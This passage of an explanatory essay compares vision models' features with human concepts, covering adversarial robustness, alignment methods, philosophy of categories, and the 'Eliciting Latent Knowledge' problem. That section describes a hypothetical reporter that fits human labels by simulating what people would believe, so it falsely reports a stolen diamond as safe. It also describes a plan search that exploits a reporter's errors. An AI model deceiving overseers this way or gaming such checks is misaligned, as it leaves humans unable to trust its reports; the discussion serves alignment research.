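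Here λ_j is the variance of the images along direction j. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. For real photographs of one kind of scene, such as bedrooms, d was about 20. For images that CLIP matched strongly to a description of such a scene, d was over 135,000, out of a possible 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would.

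The size of this difference depends partly on how the images were made. Each one began as random noise, which already varies in every direction, and was altered until the model responded strongly. If a small alteration is enough, d will be close to its maximum whatever the description. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same value as real descriptions. Photographs also understate the range of images people would accept, since people can recognise a bedroom in a speckled picture. But the networks confidently accept some images that look like noise to people, so their categories do cover different things from human ones.

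Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with a lower dimension d were more robust. Even in the most robust networks, d was far higher than it is for photographs, and only the classes with the lowest d showed signs of matching human perception.

### Robustness with more data and computing power

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested whether scale could solve the problem in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which for artificial images of perfect quality is

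$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other letters are constants estimated from the results.

Their best network classified 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly, and 73.71% under attack at the usual limit of 8/255. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance with these methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

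Human accuracy on the attacked images was estimated at only about 90%. Three members of the research team named, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network correctly, and the estimate assumes that they would have named all of the other 7,371 correctly. GPT-4 named only 44% of the 2,629 images correctly, even though the attack had targeted a different network.

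Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images the network misclassified no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the human participants made the same mistake as the network. Excluding all 727 raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%, though the human figure was bound to rise because the researchers used people's answers to decide which images to remove. At least some people could recognise the other 1,902 images, so most of the network's failures were not due to bad labels.

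Scale also helps only gradually against larger, visible changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on images with coloured patterns, added objects, changes of artistic style and other alterations. The failure rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong once they were altered, fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. By this trend, increasing the training set from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the failure rate from about 36% to 23%. Part of that gain may come from model size, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3%, although others had trained on far more data.

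Six people classified images covered by one of the most effective patterns and got more than 93% right at every pattern strength, while several models did much worse. The people and the models chose from the same ten classes. These visible patterns show another difference in what people and models can ignore, but they are not evidence of non-robust features.

Multimodal models, which process both images and text, are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks on images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that giving such models more computation per answer can improve their performance on ordinary data without improving it under attack. The extra computation helped substantially when the model had already gained some ability in training to follow its safety instructions on attacked images. The experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they do not show how vulnerable those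 models are.

For image classifiers, Persistence therefore holds much better for adversarial weakness than for texture bias. However, bugs and superposition may also contribute to adversarial weakness, so the fact that it lasts does not prove that classifiers keep relying on the same features.

### Broad categories and the AligNet method

Models can also differ from people in how they relate categories. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in November 2025. They used the odd-one-out task, in which an observer picks the image that fits least well with two others. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the vision models picked the cat because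 they relied more on background colour and texture.

To correct such differences, the researchers developed a training method called AligNet:

1. They took a large pretrained model, SigLIP-SO400M, and kept its weights fixed. They trained a small linear adapter on its output to predict people's odd-one-out choices for a few thousand images.
2. They used the adapted model as a teacher to judge millions of new triplets of ImageNet photographs. For each triplet, the teacher gives a probability for each of the three possible answers.
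3. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities.

The students' loss measures how far their probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and the student gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the loss is about 0.36. The loss is zero only when the two sets match, so the student learns the teacher's uncertainty as well as its top answer.

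Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected new human judgements at three levels. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority human answer. Guessing would match it 33% of the time.

| Comparison | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

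Before the training, the models could already tell categories apart, but at least one was barely better than chance at comparisons between broad categories. For instance, an ordinary vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, lizards were closer to other animals. The models' agreement with people could exceed the agreement among people because individuals often depart from the majority judgment, which a model can learn to predict.

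AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more human-like. For the broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training to between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. When the models had to learn classes from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy improved by up to 9.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model from 2025, matched human judgements about as well as the better vision models did before AligNet, and less well than they did afterwards.

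The first step used a linear adapter, which can only reweight and combine values that the model already computes. With this adapter, the teacher chose the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time. The maximum for any model was about 66.7%, given how often people disagree. Most of the information behind the human groupings was therefore already in the large model but weighted differently, which is the mildest grade of difference. The result covers only similarities that people can judge, so the model may still have other features with no human counterpart.

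### Judgements of image quality and naturalness

People can see that a photograph is blurred and still easily name what it shows. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) measured how much the distortions in 3,000 images changed a model's internal values, and correlated this with human ratings of how bad the distortions looked. Larger vision transformers matched the ratings less well. Training on the same images more times and using stronger data augmentation also lowered the match, while a tenfold increase in the number of different images made little difference.

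Stronger augmentation raised shape bias in the ResNet-50 experiments of Hermann and colleagues, so the same kind of training can make a model more like people on one test and less like them on another. This can happen because augmentation trains a classifier to ignore changes that do not affect the label. A perfect classifier might ignore image quality entirely. Its internal values would then be a poor guide to how people rate distortions, even if it recognised objects using the same features as people.

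The prediction errors of image generators match some human judgements well. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 image and video generators on pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as whether a face's eyes and mouth were upside down. The increase in a generator's prediction error correlated with the loss of naturalness people reported, at up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes with inconsistent lighting. The altered features had much less effect on both measures when the whole face was upside down. However, generators were less sensitive than people to small mismatches in the colour of reflections, and their errors did not track human ratings on a standard test of distorted images.

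### Why comparisons with brains disagree

Studies of brain activity have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether more accurate models are more human-like. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs, and found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the scans better (a correlation of 0.53). *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compared 43 ImageNet models with recordings from the visual areas of two macaque monkeys, and found that more accurate models tended to be less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70).

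The studies used different species, images and models, and also measured different things. Shen and colleagues compared the overall structure of the models' internal values with that of the brain activity. Qian and colleagues found the direction that best separates each pair of classes and scored every image along it. They then checked whether the model's and monkey's scores put images of the same class in a similar order, for example from the boat least like a car to the boat most like one.

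A more accurate model can correlate better with the brain overall without becoming more similar to it in how it treats individual images. Suppose a brain and a model both score images on a scale from dog to cat, with an average of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. In each, the scores for individual images scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model's scatter is unrelated to the brain's. Over equal numbers of cats and dogs, the correlation between the scores is 1/1.25 = 0.80, because both separate cats from dogs. Among the cats alone, it is zero. If the model becomes more accurate because its scatter halves, the overall correlation rises to 0.87, but the correlation among cats stays at zero.

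On the stricter measure, the similarity between models and monkeys averaged 0.29, about half the 0.57 between the two monkeys. Neither adversarial training nor larger training sets raised the models' score. A high score on the overall measure also does not require a human-like way of processing images, since language models matched the brain scans better than vision models did in Shen and colleagues' results.

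*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos, using two common brain-alignment scores. Models with very different designs and training scored practically the same in most brain regions, so these scores often cannot distinguish between models. One of the scores is calculated by fitting a weighted combination of a model's internal values to brain activity, so a model can score well if it contains the right information in any form. On that score, the best models matched a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain activity did.

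The researchers then added a stricter requirement that a model matching one human visual region also reproduce that region's characteristic pattern of similarity to the other regions. Even top-ranked models often failed, and models with nearly equal scores before this requirement now differed sharply.

### Questions that are easy for people

The leading models of late 2026 still make mistakes on simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people should find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

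Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models often fail to extract information from the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions on tasks such as reading text and tracking objects, also finds consistent weaknesses in tasks that people find easy.

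Kelly and colleagues wrote each group of questions around one that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these results do not show how often models fail at vision in general. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve images. A miscount does not imply an unfamiliar category, since a model can miscount the mugs while having the same concepts of "mug" and "steam" as a person. Error consistency would not help much in interpreting these failures, because people make too few errors on such easy questions to compare with the models' errors.

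## When a difference in features is a difference in concepts

According to the Concepts premise, we can infer which categories a network has from the features it uses. The birdwatchers who know robins by song and by plumage show that this inference can fail. Considering a case where they disagree helps show when it succeeds.

### A starling that sings like a robin

Suppose a starling has learned to imitate a robin's song. One birdwatcher hears it behind a hedge and says "robin", while another can see it and says "starling". The first then looks over the hedge and takes her answer back. She had treated the song only as evidence and dropped it when she had better evidence, so the two still share a category.

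A third birdwatcher might see the starling in full daylight and still call it a robin. He also wouldn't call a robin that had lost its voice a robin. His category is something like "birds that make this song". In a wood without mimics or mute robins, nobody would find out that his category differs from the other birdwatchers'.

Two observers who use different evidence share a concept if they sort new cases alike, or would after seeing each other's evidence. By this test, texture bias is a poor sign that networks and people have different concepts. ResNet-50 labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", but the picture shows no real animal, so it has no correct label. Networks and people mostly agree on ordinary photographs, which do have correct labels.

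Adversarial examples are better evidence of a difference in concepts. A slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, even when a network labels it as something else, and Salvatore and colleagues found that networks also confidently assign labels to images that look like noise to people. The network's categories therefore differ from ours on new cases. It is harder to say whether the network would agree with us if it had our evidence, because its weights are fixed and it has no way to look further and reconsider. The nearest equivalent is adversarial training, which we could describe as correcting a mistake about cats or as replacing one category with another, since the weights are compatible with both descriptions.

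Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs for cats and for certain speckled dogs, it might represent cats and sometimes be wrong, or represent "cats or speckled dogs" and always be right.

### Goodman's riddle and Quine's answer

The third birdwatcher's category matched the others' until the starling turned up. This situation is general, as shown by a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Buckner connects to adversarial examples. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds will be green after t, and the second that they will be blue.

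Goodman called a predicate projectible if we may extend it to new cases, as we may with "green". It is hard to say what makes a predicate projectible. We can't reject "grue" on the grounds that its definition mentions a time, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we favour "green" because it is entrenched in our practice, which might be a historical accident.

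A training set leaves the same choice between predicates open. As in Nakkiran's objection, "cat" and "cat, unless the image carries a certain faint speckle" agree on every photograph without the speckle, so the labels on those photographs fit both. The network's design and training, as well as the labels, affect which predicate it applies to new images.

W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that evolution explains the entrenchment. Green things look alike to us, he argued, because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. That gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity, but Quine regarded it as a starting point that mature sciences would gradually replace with whatever predicates worked best. Buckner points out that this defence allows for other projectible predicates that do not seem natural to us. Neural networks might have found some of them by starting from a different sense of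 similarity.

How far a predicate projects is partly an empirical question. Non-robust features project to new photographs from the same collection, but Mouton and colleagues' results on tissue slides suggest that they project less well when image quality changes.

### Buckner's argument about artefacts

Buckner does not conclude that networks have discovered alien natural kinds. His argument has five steps:

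1. Non-robust features help to classify new images, so they are not just noise.
2. A feature can be predictive and still be an artefact, which the system's own processing introduces. A lens flare tells us where the light sources in a scene are, but its shape and colour owe as much to the lens. On Buckner's cycling route in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest reliably gave him a visual migraine. The migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but it was not a feature of the forest.
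3. People's inability to recognise a feature does not make it an artefact. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us.
4. Whether something counts as an artefact depends on our purpose, and artefacts can support knowledge once we understand them. Someone who knows how flares arise can use one to locate a lamp. Someone who doesn't might take it for an object.
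5. Predictive success therefore cannot tell us whether to adopt a network's features, discard them or reinterpret them. For that we need a theory of the artefacts that networks produce.

Buckner proposes three ways to build such a theory. Researchers could trace which design choices produce which features, check whether different methods find the same ones, and test whether intervening on a feature changes anything else. For example, migraine medicine removes the aura a person sees but doesn't change the forest they are looking at.

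Li, Wang and colleagues in effect tried the second method. They found that non-robust features carry over poorly between training methods, which is limited evidence that those features are artefacts.

The third method is awkward to apply to images. Painting over the ear in a picture doesn't change the cat, so every image feature would fail the test if we intervened on the pixels. We would have to change the scene or the camera instead. If a feature disappeared when the same tissue was scanned on another machine, that would suggest it was an artefact of the scanner rather than of the network.

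A larger objection to using Buckner's argument against the Concepts premise is that an ontology consists of the categories in which a model represents the world, and those can include artefacts. A network that sorts photographs by lens flare has lens flare as one of its categories, even if it has little to do with the objects in the scene. Human ontology likewise includes colours, which many philosophers regard as partly our own contribution. Finding that a feature is an artefact lowers the value of learning it from the model, but doesn't show that the model lacks the category.

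### Whether the world supplies the categories

Quine's account makes our categories depend on our needs, whereas Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes them depend more on the world. An abstraction is a summary that discards most of the detail about something and keeps what matters for predicting its effects. To avoid an oncoming car, you need its position, speed and direction, but not the arrangement of its atoms. According to the hypothesis, the world provides only a limited set of such summaries for minds to converge on.

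Texture bias and non-robust features look like counterexamples. One reply is that still photographs are a poor sample of the world. Human vision evolved among moving, solid objects, and the outline of a leaping tiger is more useful to see than the pattern of its fur. This may explain part of the difference, but a strong shape bias doesn't require motion, since Lu and colleagues produced one with still photographs alone.

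*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the hypothesis fails more generally, because abstractions depend on an observer's senses, limitations and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the category "blue". The essay's clearest example is a game in which a player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid and flips squares between black and white. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares, but if its program has to be short, it will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second player scores points for a white rim and a black centre, so "rim" and "centre" are more useful to it. The two players have the same world, senses and memory, but end up with different categories.

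A defender of the hypothesis, replying to the essay, accepts that weak or specialised systems may use different subsets of the natural abstractions, and says that only fairly general and capable systems need nearly all of them. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but came to use both as their abilities grew. Another commenter adds that if the two players shared a board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

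This reply leaves the hypothesis open to refutation. The defender says it would count against the hypothesis if capable systems with different goals did not converge, or if systems' categories varied along a continuum instead of coming from a discrete set. But the reply makes ImageNet classifiers a weak test, since naming objects in photographs is a narrow goal. It therefore weakens the evidence from these classifiers both against the hypothesis, such as texture bias, and for it, such as a neuron that tracks trees.

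Robust features carry over across training methods better than non-robust ones. This fits a modest version of the hypothesis, under which we would expect natural abstractions to appear in many kinds of learner and accidental ones to vary. We still don't know why the less widely shared features are so useful to the networks that learn them.

### Olah's curve

Another reply to the counterexamples is that these networks were simply not good enough. It draws on a curve proposed by Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks. evhub (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and Olah endorsed the description. The curve shows how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable:

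- Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand.
- Somewhat stronger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones.
- As models approach human performance, their concepts become clearer and more like ours.
- Beyond human performance, their concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

Olah expects the alien concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who masters them, but to take more and more effort to learn. He says he learned a lot from ImageNet models about telling dog breeds apart, which suggests that people can learn some unfamiliar features.

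On this account, texture bias and non-robust features belong to the confused stage and should fade as models gain capacity. Texture bias did fade in later models, but the capacity explanation does not fit all the evidence. Hermann and colleagues gave ResNet-50 a shape preference without making it larger. As in adversarial training, the network became more human-like on one measure but worse at its main task.

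evhub supports the rising part of the curve by arguing that more powerful models tend to have clearer concepts, and gives the example that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. But InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, had a lower shape bias than AlexNet in the original cue-conflict test. One network can evidently be easier to interpret than another and less human-like in its choice of cues. Daniel Filan also found the evidence weak in a later review of the post. He noted that when researchers search widely for the images that most activate a unit, they often get bizarre pictures, so they may not know what the unit represents.

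A more serious problem is that the curve can fit almost any result unless someone first specifies where a model lies on it. A model with strange features may be too weak or too strong. Larger vision transformers match human ratings of image quality less well, which could be the start of the alien stage, but some large models group lizards with plants, which looks more like the confused stage. Comparing a model with human performance does not establish where it lies, because the same model can beat people on heavily distorted photographs and miscount coffee mugs.

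The curve would yield a risky prediction if researchers fixed the task and the measure in advance. They could train models of increasing size on the same photographs of dog breeds, from well below human accuracy to well above it, and test how accurately people can predict what activates each model's features. The curve implies that the accuracy of their predictions will fall, rise to a second peak when the models perform about as well as humans, and then fall again, so a steady decline would refute it.

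### Whether models are converging

Huh, Cheung and colleagues claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that did well on a wider range of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

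They also prove a result about an idealised world. Let P(a, b) be the probability that observations a and b occur close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) the probabilities of each alone. Under suitable conditions, a contrastive network learns to measure the similarity of a and b, up to a constant, by

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If dogs and leads occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, K is about 2.1. How often events occur together is a fact about the world, so networks with different sensors would learn the same similarities. But the proof requires each sensor to preserve all the information about an event. A black-and-white camera does not, so the result does not affect the essay's point about senses.

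Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to the image model, and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption according to the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. It rose as the language models improved but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

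*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can appear more similar by chance. Two unrelated values measured on 1,024 pictures typically have a correlation of about 0.03. Comparing two models with 1,000 internal values each gives a million such pairs, and some similarity measures add up these small correlations. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score researchers find. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

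After the correction, the correlation between the language models' ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Models are increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

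*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement between image and language models about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other vehicle. Among 15 million, an image model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while a language model's is a caption about the same make. The agreement score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew, while pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words.

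Image and language models seem to share broad categories but organise the members of each differently. This is only indirect evidence about people, because text reflects human concepts but can leave out similarities that people see, such as two cars being in the same pose. Agreement between image models doesn't show that they are human-like either, since early CNNs made errors much more like each other's than like people's. Some similarity between models may also come from shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones.

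The disjunction problem applies here too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the convergence claim has no adequate criterion for what a representation is about. Two models could arrange the same pictures in the same way but respond to different properties of them.

### Labels and photographs come from people

People supply a classifier's labels, so its output can be judged correct or incorrect by their standard. Suppose the third birdwatcher had learned the word "robin" from the other two, who corrected his mistakes. If he then called the starling a robin, we would say he had misunderstood their word, and we would be less inclined to credit him with a category of his own. A network that labels an altered cat "dog" is in much the same position. Its errors may show that it has learned our category poorly, as Goodfellow and colleagues thought.

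This reasoning does not extend to the internal features, which nobody labelled. If a network relies on a faint pattern that groups images in a way no human category does, it has not misapplied a human word, because no word exists for that grouping. The Concepts premise is therefore false as a general rule but plausible for some non-robust features. It is not plausible for texture, since people already have the category "fur".

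The second effect is that we can infer little from agreement on the labels about which categories a network would form on its own, because training rewards it for agreeing. Models trained without labels are a better test. The main image model in Koepke and colleagues' study, DINOv2, learned from images without labels or captions, yet shared broad categories with language models. Those categories evidently do not depend on giving the image model a list of classes.

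Even so, people chose what to photograph and write about, and they usually centered the object of interest in the frame. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias among researchers, who often set out to build systems that resemble people. Training a model on recordings from sensors that nobody aimed at anything in particular would be a stronger test of whether the categories come from the world.

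## What it costs to translate a vision model's knowledge into human terms

Some non-robust features may belong to categories that people lack. A model's knowledge of them would be hard to translate only if no short rule connects its variables to ours. The difficulty also depends on whether someone wants an answer in human terms or an account of how the model reached it. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", by Christiano and colleagues, is about getting the answer.

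### Two reporters that fit the same data

In the vault example, the AI system that guards the diamond uses a predictor. This model takes recent camera video and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

If a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report such facts.

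The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- A direct translator maps the predictor's variables to human concepts and answers from the result.
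- A human simulator looks only at the actions and the video, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same loss there. If people mislabel some training examples, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. When a thief deceives the camera so well that nobody could tell, the translator gives the answer that the diamond is gone, while the simulator gives the answer that it is safe.

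Better labels help only up to a point. Someone who secretly tampers with the camera can label the video correctly even if the video would fool everyone else. But a reporter could fit those labels by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss a trick that no person understands.

The same problem can arise with an image classifier. Suppose we train a language model to explain a classifier's answers, using explanations that people wrote for ordinary photographs. For a cat, people mention ears and whiskers. The language model can fit these explanations by learning to describe what people notice, whatever features the classifier uses. If a faint alteration then makes the classifier label a cat "dog", the language model will probably attribute the label to something doglike in the picture rather than to the alteration.

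### Ontology mismatches and the size of the predictor

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a simplified version of the problem, in which the predictor reasons with a network of variables linked by probabilities and the task is to match them to human concepts. They describe three kinds of mismatch:

- The AI system uses lower-level variables than people do, such as atoms where people think of solid objects.
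- It uses higher-level variables that people lack. For example, it might predict events from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs.
- The mismatch is "messy", and people might not recognise the system's variables as abstractions at all.

The report is mainly concerned with messy mismatches between human and model concepts, and considers a deep mismatch about physics unlikely. For example, a system might reason directly from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy of parts and wholes. Non-robust features could be a small example, if many of them are faint patterns that do not combine into parts and objects. The report's own example is large language models, whose internal workings people only partly recognise, though it allows that these models may mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to find.

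Penalising complexity during training could favour the direct translator over the simulator, but this may work less well for larger predictors. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world, while the translator needs only the rules that connect the predictor's variables to human concepts. However, the translator may grow with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size.

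Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits to write down, and the translator needs 100 bits for each of the predictor's variables relevant to the diamond. If there are 1,000 such variables, the translator takes 100,000 bits and gets a smaller penalty than the simulator. The simulator gets the smaller penalty if there are a million, because the translator then takes 100 million bits.

The translator becomes long when the variables are relevant to the question in many unrelated ways, as they would be in a messy mismatch. Having many variables does not always make it long, since one rule was enough for the system with a variable for every point in space.

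Penalising computing time raises a similar difficulty, since even a short rule may require looking up a huge number of variables. The translator could save time by reusing the predictor's computations. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether well-chosen training questions could make this advantage large enough.

Their argument is about the worst case, so they reject a training method if they can describe any plausible predictor for which it would fail, even if that predictor is unlikely. The argument therefore shows that translation could require a lot of resources, but not that it will for real vision models.

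### The cost for each grade of difference

The success of AligNet's linear adapter suggests that a vision model's knowledge is easy to translate into human terms when the model and a person use the same features but weigh them differently.

If the model uses a hidden cue that people could describe, the translation is short, but someone has to find the cue first. Turning up the contrast would reveal the editing-software grid. The researchers who studied race in X-rays, however, processed the images in many ways without identifying the cue. Nobody can know in advance how long such a search will take.

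Christiano and colleagues suggest that acquiring knowledge by training a network may sometimes take far fewer resources than acquiring it by doing science. For instance, training a system to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. They want a method that adds little to the resources needed to train the original model, and a research project for every hidden cue would add too much.

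If a feature has no short description, its translation must be either long or lossy. Take the earlier example of 100 independent faint patterns, each of which has a correlation of only 0.1 with the label. Suppose someone manages to describe them one at a time. If the patterns are normally distributed and the two classes are equally common, a person who adds up the described patterns would reach the following accuracy:

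| Patterns described | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 100 | 84% |

No single pattern matters much, so a short summary has to leave out most of what the classifier uses.

### Reporting a verdict and explaining its grounds

The example with one strong, noisy feature and one faint, reliable feature shows how little an explanation might cover. The classifier's average score for an image in the positive class is 26, with 1 coming from the noisy feature and 25 from the faint one. If people can understand only the noisy feature, an explanation in human terms covers 1/26 of the evidence, or about 4%.

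This explanation could still appear successful, because someone who knew only the noisy feature would correctly predict the classifier's answer on about 84% of images. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model's evidence an explanation covers.

A vision model's answer may need no translation. If the positive class is "cat", people chose that category and labelled the examples, and the model learned to map images to the label. The last step in a ResNet-18 is a weighted sum of 512 values for each class. People can read the answer without understanding those values, but to explain why the model gave it, they have to describe what the values respond to.

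In the vault example, people mainly need to know whether the diamond would still be there. If it would be gone, they can reject the plan without knowing how the thief would take it. But they lack reliable labels for the cases that matter most, because a person who saw the misleading video would label it "safe". A photograph of a cat is easier to label reliably, because someone can usually find out what was in front of the camera.

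Understanding why a model classifies an image as it does would give people another way to check its output when they cannot trust the labels. But a flexible translator can appear to find a concept that the model lacks. With 512 values per image, a weighted sum and a threshold can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of up to 513 images, except in unusual cases, such as when one image's values are the average of two others'. Fitting a few hundred labels would therefore not be evidence that the model represents the concept.

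Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about interpretability research, which tries to read a network's knowledge from its internal workings. In the hardest cases, the translation is more complex than the network, so it could contain structure the researchers were looking for but the network lacks.

### Whether explanations can be both faithful and meaningful

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. In the two-feature example, a small change to the faint feature affects the score 250 times as much as an equal change to the noisy one. A method that removed the faint feature because it looked like random noise would produce a readable explanation that left out most of what the classifier uses.

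Their claim is too strong for non-robust features in general, because people could describe some of them, such as the editing-software grid or the texture of a dog's nose. It is plausible only for non-robust features with no short description.

Even for these features, an explanation can be incomplete without being misleading. It could attribute 4% of the evidence to a visible shape and the rest to a pattern nobody has managed to describe. That would be useful to a hospital, because it would then know to retest the classifier after buying a new scanner. So the more defensible claim is that an explanation of such a model cannot be complete, short and in human terms at once.

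### Selecting plans for a reporter's approval

A reporter would probably also be a neural network, and might rely on non-robust features of its own. If the system searches for plans that the reporter approves, the search selects for the reporter's mistakes as well as for good plans. It could then work like an adversarial attack even though nobody intends one.

If good plans are rare, a random search can yield mostly bad plans even when an accurate reporter screens them. Suppose one plan in 1,000 keeps the diamond safe, and the reporter approves every good plan and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 plans, it approves 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so about 91% of the approved plans would fail. A search that uses the reporter's scores to improve each plan could do worse, because it can move towards bad plans that the reporter wrongly approves.

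Reznik and colleagues show that such a search does not need access to a network's internal workings. Their program made the pictures that divided adversarially trained networks using only the networks' output probabilities, trying 22 candidates per round for at most 500 rounds. Even on pictures where all ten human judges agreed, each targeted network matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. The same networks agreed with individual people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures made to target other networks.

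These figures do not estimate how often a reporter would fail. The search required one of the two networks to be wrong whenever people agreed, but a search for one reporter's approval would not require an error. The result does show that adversarial training against small changes gives little protection when a search can change the whole picture, and a plan that affects what the camera sees could make changes that large.

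A second reporter could catch some mistakes if the search had no access to its answers. The networks did better on pictures that did not target them, which supports this idea, although they still predicted people's choices less well than other people's majority answers did. The vault's reporter also has some protection that an image classifier lacks, because it reads the predictor's variables, which the search can influence only through the actions it proposes.

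### Changing the model instead of translating it

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making models robust and interpretable will require building human assumptions into training. Adversarial training is one way to do this, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much accuracy 186 models lost through adversarial training. The table includes only models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images like CIFAR-10, but with 100 categories.

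| Images and attack limit in training | Models | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
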